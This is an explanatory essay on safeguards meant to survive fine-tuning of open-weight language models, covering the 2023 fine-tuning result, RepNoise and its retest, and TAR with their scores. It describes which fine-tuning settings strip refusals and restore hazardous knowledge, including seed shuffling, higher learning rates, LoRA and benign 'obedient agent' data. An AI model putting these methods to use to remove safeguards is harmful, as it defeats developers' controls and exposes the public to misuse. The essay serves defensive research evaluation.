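# Retests of tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight language models, and what their failures imply for research priorities

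## Open-weight models, fine-tuning attacks and what a durable safeguard must do

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests. Since 2024, several research groups have published methods meant to preserve this training even when someone with the weights tries to undo it. Other researchers have retested those methods, and most did badly.

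### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of model release, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public, with models available only through an app or programming interface in between. Some companies in the middle of the scale also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines without giving them the weights. Publishing the weights is the step that matters for safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

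In a closed deployment, users reach the model only through the developer's servers. The developer can filter requests and answers, log what customers do, ban accounts, and replace the model if it misbehaves. None of these safeguards is part of the weights. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own hardware and can leave off any filter the developer packaged with it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting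 sites can take a model down, which probably stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

Tse and colleagues call safety training, which the developer builds into the weights, the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Their estimate of the remaining risk therefore depends largely on whether that training survives further training by someone else.

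Not everyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and the largest models take a lot of computing power even to run. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the original developer's. But once one competent team strips the safeguards from a model and uploads the result, an ordinary user only needs to download it.

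### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of new examples. Each example pairs a request *u* with the response *a* that the trainer wants. The model assigns that response some probability, and the loss measures how improbable the model finds the wanted responses:

```
L(θ) = − Σ log p(a | u; θ)
```

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and the sum runs over a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss fastest, so the trainer moves the weights the opposite way:

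```
θ  ←  θ − η ∇L(θ)
```

Each such update is called a gradient step. Training software uses a more refined rule, but the idea is the same. Five passes through ten examples, in batches of ten, take five steps.

The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. Values around 2 × 10⁻⁵ are common in this literature. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model, and one that is too high can make it useless. Trainers often begin with a warm-up, raising the learning rate from near zero to its full value over the first 30 or 100 steps, for example, because large early updates can leave the model with useless weights. The random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. In fine-tuning, the random choice that matters most for the later cases is the data order, which is the order in which the model sees the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed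 end with somewhat different weights.

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each large weight matrix, trains a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA pair of rank 8 for the same matrix has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers lets people fine-tune fairly large models on modest hardware.

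This goes beyond engineering because safeguards react differently to different kinds of fine-tuning. The attacker chooses the learning rate, and a safeguard that holds at one rate can collapse at another.

### Refusal training, unlearning and the 2023 result

Developers have two main ways of training a safeguard into an existing model: refusal training and unlearning. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, either by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals or by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. It leaves the model's knowledge of subjects like pathogens and malware in place. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. The researcher assembles a forget set, such as papers on hazardous biology, and a retain set of material the model should still handle well, then trains the model to fail on the forget set while maintaining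 its performance on the retain set. If unlearning works, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still gets nothing useful.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, described unlearning as a tool for closed models. A provider could let a customer fine-tune a model, then remove any hazardous knowledge before putting the model into service. Open-weight models are much harder to defend because attackers can fine-tune them after the developer has applied its last safeguard.

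In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how easily fine-tuning can undo refusal training. They took Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had trained at length to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then gave it 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, the share of answers given the worst grade, rose from 0.3% before the attack to 50.0% after five gradient steps on ten examples. It was 80.3% with 50 examples and about the same with 100.

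The researchers did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Ten examples raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening of the training data did not stop them. Keeping a model closed is therefore not enough to protect it if the company sells fine-tuning and supervises it poorly. When the researchers mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into 100 harmful ones, the rate after fine-tuning was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safe examples. OpenAI could require this mixture for all its customers' fine-tuning, but Meta cannot impose it on someone who has a copy of Llama.

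The paper also showed that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user means no harm. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. The researchers suspected that the models were partly forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. They concluded that current safety training makes fairly shallow changes to a model.

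These models are old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that at least one attack was highly effective against each model.

### What "durable" can mean

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for any attack that changes a model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Fine-tuning is the most common form, and deleting selected weights is another. A jailbreak is a cleverly worded request that leaves the model unchanged, so a developer who tests a model only with jailbreaks learns little about what will happen to it after an open release.

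Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. Only the second condition looks attainable. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removal onerous. Durability is therefore a matter of how much work removal takes. That ranges from the five steps of 2023 to the work of training a comparable model from scratch, since an attacker who can do that has no need to break this one.

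Any claim about that cost needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker has, knows and can do. In the threat model of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), the defender releases a model with a safeguard in it. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The defender succeeds if the released model is capable and still scores well on a safety measure after fine-tuning, across a broad range of strong attacks. Without the capability condition, a developer could succeed by overwriting the weights with random noise, because no fine-tuning of that length would make the resulting model dangerous or useful.

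The phrase "across a broad range of strong attacks" leaves unclear whether to look at the average attack or the best one. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, trace this to two traditions. Safety engineers have mostly worried about accidents, for which probability is the right tool because a fault that occurs once in a million uses is rare. Security engineers assume an opponent, who may be able to trigger that same fault every time.

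Open-weight models raise both an average-case safety problem and a worst-case security problem. A company that fine-tunes Llama on its customer-service records and accidentally weakens the refusals has the first problem, and a defence that halves the damage is worth having. Someone who wants help with a weapon poses the second. That person can run the attack repeatedly, test each result and keep the best. Changing the random seed is enough to make a new run. Suppose a single run breaks a safeguard one time in five, which would look respectable as an average. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, after five runs and 89% after ten.

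A worst-case claim can be limited in scope. Qi, Wei and colleagues give the example of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The standard from UL (2009), the American testing organisation behind the rating, limits the TL-15 test to the door and front face; other classes cover the whole body of the safe, or add torches and explosives. A buyer who knows these limits can have a guard check the safe often enough to interrupt a break-in. A comparable claim for a language model would specify the kinds of tampering that its makers tried, the range of settings and the number of steps, and would cover nothing beyond them. The comparison is too favourable to the model in one respect, because no guard interrupts an attack on downloaded weights, and an attacker who fails loses only computing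 time and can start again from a fresh copy.

A fair test within a threat model must also include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts using knowledge of the particular defence. A defence may stop every standard attack only because nobody has yet studied how it works. Researchers in image recognition had already found this with one published defence after another.

### How researchers keep score

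The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by Li and colleagues. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, gives the breakdown as 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, so these serve as a proxy, covering knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, borders on it or forms a component of it. A model with a low score probably knows too little to help much with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, since it may know the facts and be unable to assemble them into a plan. Che and colleagues measured about 70% on the biology questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that several of the later experiments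 use. If unlearning lowers such a model's score to 25% and an attack raises it back to 65%, the attack has undone most of the safeguard's effect.

To test refusals, researchers give the model harmful requests and grade its answers, nearly always using another model as the judge. Harmfulness scores from different papers can't be compared directly because the scales vary. The 2023 experiments used a scale of 1 to 5, while StrongREJECT, the measure in *TamperBench*, runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The attack success rate is a simpler measure, the share of attempts that produce the intended harmful output.

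Neither kind of score is very informative without a test of general ability. The standard test is MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It shows whether a defence works by making the model less capable overall. It also helps researchers avoid overrating attacks, since fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to every request but is no longer able to help with any. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a related test, by at most 10%.

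We can use these measures to ask whether researchers and funders should keep trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, or should prioritise closed deployment and weight security, which means protecting a closed model's weights from theft. The answer depends on how the published defences fared when outsiders retested them, and on whether the failures came from particular methods or from the task itself.

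## Representation noising and its retest

In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues proposed one of the first defences meant to work after an attacker has the weights. Earlier studies had suggested that refusal training teaches a model to avoid harmful material without removing it, which would explain why a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. The paper's method, RepNoise, is therefore meant to destroy the material.

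### How RepNoise works

A language model works in layers, each of which passes its activations on to the next. Rosati and colleagues call the activations for a piece of text its representation. RepNoise trains the model on pairs of examples, in which the same harmful question comes once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. The training minimises this loss:

```
L = ℓ_stability − α · log(ℓ_ascent) + β · ℓ_noise
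```

The numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms count. (This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The formula in its main text swaps the two letters and has no logarithm.)

The stability term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low keeps the model fluent and keeps it refusing.

The ascent term is the same loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, so the model learns to assign harmful answers a low probability. The logarithm keeps the term from outweighing the others. Rosati and colleagues compute the term from the activations of every layer, because a model can lower a penalty on its final output by changing only its last few layers.

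The noise term measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, so lowering it makes those activations look random. The calculation skips the words of the question because the model has to understand a question to refuse it. Both terms that deal with harmful text seem necessary. When the researchers dropped either one, their strongest attack worked about as well as on an undefended model.

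The reasoning behind the noise term uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. It is zero when the first tells you nothing about the second. Let X be the input text, Z its representation and Y the output. The input can affect the output only through the representation, so

```
I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)
```

If Z were pure noise for every harmful text, the right-hand side would be zero, and the model could not produce a harmful answer that fitted the question. An attacker would then have to rebuild the representations layer by layer, which should take far more training than adjusting the last few layers. Rosati and colleagues support this with a theorem about how likely training is to move the model from the released weights to harmful ones. They derive it by simplifying an earlier model of training, leaving out its random part and setting another term to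 zero.

This argument has a gap, because the inequality holds for a fixed set of weights and the attacker will change them. Noisy activations at release do not show that the weights have lost what they need to produce harmful answers. In principle, a small change to an early layer could scramble the activations in all later layers while leaving those layers' weights nearly intact, and reversing that change would undo the damage. Only experiments can show whether RepNoise changes the model more deeply than this.

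### What its authors reported

Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-Chat using 10,000 pairs based on BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and animal abuse. They then attacked the model with one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, and put 300 harmful questions to the result. A small classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The average before any attack was 0.05, with or without RepNoise. After the attacks it was:

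| Learning rate | Harmful examples | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Qi, Wei and colleagues, who ran the retest, summarise this as the model still refusing over 90% of harmful questions. None of the other defences in the comparison withstood all six attacks. The model's MMLU score fell by only one point, from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. But it complied fully with only 71% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 88% before.

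The paper reports several weaknesses, and Rosati and colleagues' NeurIPS slides warn under the main results that "RepNoise Can be Broken!" Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ broke the defence, raising the score to 0.74. A second pass through the same number of examples at 8 × 10⁻⁵ or above also broke it. Fine-tuning on just 100 examples built from HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74 as well, so the defence depended on the attacker using data like the defender's.

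The weakness that matters most for the retest is the method's sensitivity to the random seed, which Rosati and colleagues report in an appendix. With seed 42, which they used for all the main results, the score after the strongest attack was 0.11. With seeds 7 and 17 it was 0.75 and 0.77, no better than with no defence. Elsewhere in the appendix they describe seed 17 as a success, which contradicts their table. They left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of this sensitivity.

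The defence was just as sensitive to its other settings. Doubling the learning rate used to train it, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵, raised the score after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74. The researchers used a wide search to find settings that worked, and they report the search results on that same attack. Such a search can select settings that happen to survive one particular run.

### The same attack with the data shuffled

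Qi and colleagues first tested the published RepNoise model with its original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The code gave the model examples in a fixed order and always selected the most probable next word when generating answers, so the attack had no randomness. With this setup, they reproduced the published scores. They then turned on shuffling, so that each run had its own data order, and repeated every attack with five seeds.

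At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as undefended Llama. The retest reports no such match at the lowest rate. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the original numbers were correct, but they came from a single run, and scores varied very widely between runs.

Variation between random seeds is a bigger problem for a defence when it comes from the attack than when it comes from training the defence. The original attack code had no random element, so the variation reported in the original paper's appendix presumably came from training the defence. A developer can deal with that variation by training several versions and releasing the best. But the attacker controls the order of the data in the attack, and can keep trying different orders after the model is released. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend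 repeating each attack with different seeds and reporting the worst result for the defence.

Five attack runs were enough to break RepNoise, but five failed runs would be only weak evidence that a defence works. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, five failures rule out only values of *p* above 45% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out values above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The original evaluation had one run per setting, which rules out almost nothing. Each of these runs needed only one graphics processor in the retest, so repeating them is fairly easy.

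Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with the standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. This attack broke the defence more consistently and left the RepNoise model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Part of the reason may be a mistake they found in the original code. Training software pads short examples with filler so that all the examples in a batch have the same length. The original code also trained the model to predict this filler, while the standard program trained it only on the answers. The attacks differed in other ways too, including the method for selecting each word of the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mistake mattered. Still, the result is relevant in practice because a real attacker would probably use the standard program.

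They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and run the attack. It isn't obvious whether this helped the defence or the attack, since both used the questions. They therefore collected 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions, with no overlap between the defence, attack and test sets. The models with and without RepNoise again scored about the same.

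### Whether anything was removed

In the last experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model using only harmless data. They tried two sets of 100 examples, going through each set 25 times. One set taught the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent". The other contained ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which they picked with a technique for finding harmless data that weakens safety training. Either set largely restored the model's harmful answers, with less than half the computation of the original 10,000-example attack.

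They conclude that RepNoise had probably not removed the harmful information. If a model has really lost the ability to do something, training it on data with no information about that thing should not bring the ability back. (They found a similar recovery in TAR, the other defence they tested.)

I think this inference is right about what an attacker can get, though it leaves open what was going on inside the model. A hundred ordinary instructions can't contain the answers to questions about 14 kinds of harm, so the model must already have had what it needed to answer them, though not necessarily as a separate store of harmful skill. One of the BeaverTails questions asks for tips on picking pockets, and a model with its general knowledge intact could probably work out an answer once it was willing to give one. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) similarly argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses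 are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models already encode a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to draw it out. If that happened here, RepNoise mostly changed whether the model would answer, as refusal training does, but the defense failed under either explanation.

Rosati and colleagues' own measurements give little support even to the narrower claim that their method removes some of the harmful information, where removal means reducing the mutual information between representations and outputs. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's activations whether a text was harmful. With β at 0.001, the setting used for the main results and the published model, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original Llama, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). An earlier version with β at 4 reduced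 the probe's accuracy more clearly. Yet in their tests of different settings, a model with β at 4 reached a harmfulness score of 0.65 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the main version. If removing information were what protected the model, we would expect the model with β at 4 to resist the attack better. The probe is an imperfect test, since recognising harmful text is not the same as being able to write it.

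Rosati and colleagues had also tried harmless fine-tuning, with GPT-4 grading the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Ten examples of the obedient persona raised the undefended model's average from 1.02 to 4.2 and the RepNoise model's from 1.03 to 3.4. The full Alpaca collection raised the undefended model's average from 1.02 to 1.68 and the RepNoise model's from 1.16 to 2.13. They describe this as a successful defence against both, but it looks to me more like a modest benefit in the first case and a small harm in the second.

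### Later evidence and the authors' position

In their retest, presented at ICLR in 2025, Qi and colleagues cautioned against relying too much on such methods "in their current state". RepNoise's first author, Domenic Rosati, now takes a similar view. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026), he and his colleagues write that existing methods of this kind "fail under systematic evaluation", and cite the retest as evidence.

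They also ran a new test, using RepNoise to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The defended model scored 32.5% on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised that to 62.9% in 40 steps. At a fifth of that rate, the model had reached only 46.8% after 510 steps, so an attacker who can set the rate would choose the higher one.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that a motivated attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of methods that slow down harmful training, including a new one of their own. They still think that slowing such training can help prevent accidents.

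RepNoise seems to slow some attacks. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tested it against LoRA fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B while developing a rival method. At a low learning rate, the share of harmful answers stayed below 17% through 20 passes over the harmful data, then reached 43% after 50 passes and 56% after 100. With five passes, increasing the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ raised the share from 10% to 55%. Under the strongest attacks, the share also exceeded 50% with their own method.

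The value of such a delay depends on the attacker's budget. In an online forum exchange, *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?*, one participant pointed out that a single pass through 10,000 examples costs very little compared with training a model. The commenter suggested that a defence meant to stop enthusiasts from unlocking a popular model should withstand at least $1 million of effort.

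## How Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) works and what its authors reported

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in August 2024, makes attacks part of the training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how well the copy now handles such material, and adjusts the original model's weights to make similar attacks less effective. In an October 2024 talk, co-author Mantas Mazeika described TAR as adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model's weights instead of its inputs. RepNoise, by contrast, scrambles a model's activations for harmful text, which is meant to make them slow for an attacker to repair.

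The idea dates back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), in which Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognise people's professions from short biographies while making it hard to fine-tune for recognising their gender. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to keep the model's gender guesses about as poor as those of a model starting from random weights, even when the test attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to image classifiers and image generators. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on ten forbidden kinds of image, one of its classifiers averaged 15.2% accuracy under the most successful of three attacks, compared with 62.7% for a model trained from scratch on the same images.

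Neither method carried over easily to large language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's MMLU score fell to 27.2%, close to guessing. With their adaptation of the 2022 method, the model scored 49.1% on MMLU, but attacks raised its score on the WMDP biology questions to 50.6% on average.

### An attack inside the training loop

The first of TAR's two stages installs an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, which assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a fixed random vector and trains the model's activations on the forget set to point in those directions. A standard language-modelling loss on the retain set limits the damage to the model's other capabilities.

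The second stage nests one loop inside another. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop tests the attacked copy, then makes one change to the original weights. For hazardous knowledge, training repeats this 750 times, and the aim is to solve:

```
minimise over θ:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ]  +  λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)
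```

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. E averages over the attacks used in training. D_TR is harmful text held back from the simulated attacker, and L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model does badly on that text. D_retain is the retain set. The two λ values set how much each part counts. For biology they were 4 and 1.

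The retain loss protects the model's other abilities:

```
L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G0(x)‖² ]
```

Here E averages over passages x from the retain set, and L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss. h_θ(x) is the current model's activations on the passage, and h_G0(x) is the activations of the model as it was after the first stage. The squared term penalizes differences between the two, which makes the model keep processing harmless text much as it did before. Without this term, the finished biology model scored 49.6% on MMLU instead of 54.9%.

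Both stages mattered. Random Mapping alone reduced the WMDP biology score to 27.3%, but attacks raised it to 59.4% on average. With the second stage alone, the score was about 47% both before and after the attacks. With both stages, it was 24.0% before the attacks and 31.3% after.

### Avoiding the derivative of an attack

To update θ, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in the released weights would affect the model after an attack. Suppose the attack is a single gradient step with learning rate η on the attacker's loss ℓ, which gives the attacked weights θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ). By the chain rule, the gradient that the defender wants is

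```
∇_θ L_TR(θ′) = (I − ηH) · ∇L_TR(θ′)
```

where ∇L_TR(θ′) on the right is the gradient at the attacked weights, I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. H has a row and a column for each of the model's eight billion weights. An attack of 64 steps brings in 64 such factors, each evaluated at a different point along the way.

TAR drops the H terms, which amounts to treating the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights. This ignores how a change in the original weights would also change the path the attack takes, but it lets the developer compute an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. The shortcut comes from meta-learning, where researchers use similar nested loops to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR instead looks for starting weights from which the model learns a particular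 task slowly.

Tamirisa and colleagues also save computation by measuring the tamper-resistance loss at several points in each simulated attack, for example every fourth step. This works because the weights partway through a 64-step attack are also the result of a shorter one. They still ran 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning (750 attacks of 64 steps each) on eight data-centre GPUs.

They also tried simulated attacks of 8, 16 and 32 steps, and settled on 64 as a compromise between protection and the compute needed for training. In a test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss tended to stay high for longer when the simulated attacks had been longer. Protection lasted well beyond the number of steps simulated, which is encouraging, but the loss eventually fell, which suggests that this kind of training only delays an attack.

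### Why the loss rewards uncertainty

The attacker minimizes cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the obvious choice for the tamper-resistance loss is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The 2022 method made this choice, and Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with it.

One is that the training can diverge. Deng and colleagues had shown why for classifiers. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw score for option i is

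```
ŷ_i − y_i
```

where ŷ_i is the predicted probability of that option, and y_i is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. In normal training this shrinks as the predictions improve. A defender who is trying to make the predictions worse gets a larger gradient as the training succeeds, so the updates don't settle down.

The other problem with cross-entropy is more damaging for a defence. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker would only have to continue past the first few.

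TAR therefore uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

```
entropy = − Σ p_i log p_i
```

Here p_i is the probability of token i. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so entropy reaches its maximum, log 128,256 or about 11.76, when the model assigns every token the same probability. At that point cross-entropy is also 11.76 whatever the correct token is, and the model's output contains no information about the next token. The outer loop pushes the attacked copy towards this state. By the end of training, entropy on the held-back harmful text stayed high throughout the 64-step attacks.

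The case for entropy is mostly empirical. Tamirisa and colleagues had already capped the cross-entropy loss in the comparison they show, so its lack of an upper limit can't fully explain the difference. Deng and colleagues had reached a similar answer from the gradient argument. One of their replacement losses also pushes a classifier towards giving every option the same probability, and the loss's gradient shrinks to zero as the classifier approaches that point.

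### Results on hazardous knowledge

The first version of the TAR paper set the attacker's budget in its threat model at 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and its abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps. In the version that Tamirisa and colleagues published at ICLR in 2025, the example budget is 500 steps, and the abstract says hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Both versions exclude attackers who can spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost. The experiments don't cover the wide range of budgets between 5,000 steps and training a new model. The threat model also excludes jailbreaks.

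The main experiment applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The table compares the biology results with those for RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The MMLU scores exclude biology-related subjects, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
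|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU, 2024 version (28 attacks) | 65.8 | 31.2 | 57.7 |
| TAR, 2024 version (28 attacks) | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| RMU, 2025 version (26 attacks) | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR, 2025 version (26 attacks) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR kept far more of its effect than RMU did on either set of figures. In the other two subjects, the 2025 averages after attack were 27.1% for chemistry and 28.6% for cybersecurity, though the undefended model's scores were lower there to begin with, at 47.8% and 46.4%.

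TAR reduced the model's general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 67.3% to 54.9%, and since guessing gives 25%, it lost nearly 30% of its score above chance. More than half of the loss appeared after Random Mapping alone, which left MMLU at 59.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues lowered λ_TR from 4 to 1, the MMLU score was 62.5%, but the average WMDP biology score after attack was 40.8%. They compare this to the trade-off between robustness and performance in image recognition.

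They also checked whether honest users could still adapt the model. Fine-tuning the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its score on two MMLU economics subjects from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. This result counts in TAR's favour, because a safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the weights.

### The attacks that succeeded

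These averages hide the worst cases, but the 2025 version also gives a score for each of the 26 attacks on the biology model. Eighteen of them left it at 30% or below. The other eight were:

| Change to the attack | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|
| Another update rule, Adadelta | 43% and 44% |
| A learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets | 53% and 52% |
| A learning rate one-tenth of the lowest used in TAR's training | 60% and 61% |
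| LoRA instead of full-parameter fine-tuning | 68% and 62% |

The model recovered to 68%, close to undefended Llama's 70.5%. Each figure is an average over three runs with different seeds. The weakness to LoRA also matters because an attacker with modest hardware would probably try LoRA first.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the defence's robustness to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates varies, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the attacks simulated in training. For biology, training simulated six attacks, all full-parameter fine-tuning with the same update rule, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. Their explanation fits most of the failures, but TAR also withstood some changes it had not trained against, including different batch sizes and a new source of harmful biology text. The cybersecurity model also held at the very low learning rate, which its training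 had not included. So it is hard to predict from the training attacks alone where the defence will fail.

The choice of test attacks also affects the average. Most of the 26 attacks come in pairs that differ only in learning rate, and a set with more LoRA variants would have made TAR look worse. Some of the tests came from TAR's development. An earlier version of TAR broke when the attacker trained on harmful and harmless text in separate stages, so Tamirisa and colleagues added this type of attack to the simulated ones. The score after the test version of that attack fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%.

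They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, and suggest that future work could easily fix the rest. The improvement was large and extended to attacks other than the one they added. But developers have to find each weakness before release, and attackers can try methods that the developers never simulated. Qi and colleagues later broke TAR by changing the details of its fine-tuning attacks.

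### A much weaker result for refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals. A model that refuses has to produce a sensible refusal, so they replaced the high-entropy goal with the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. Here, that loss is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful reply by a wider margin than a reference model does. The outer loop measured it after each simulated attack.

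The test attacks each made ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Afterwards the researchers tried a fixed set of jailbreaks from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and counted how many worked:

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning (average) | MT-Bench (conversation quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
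| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

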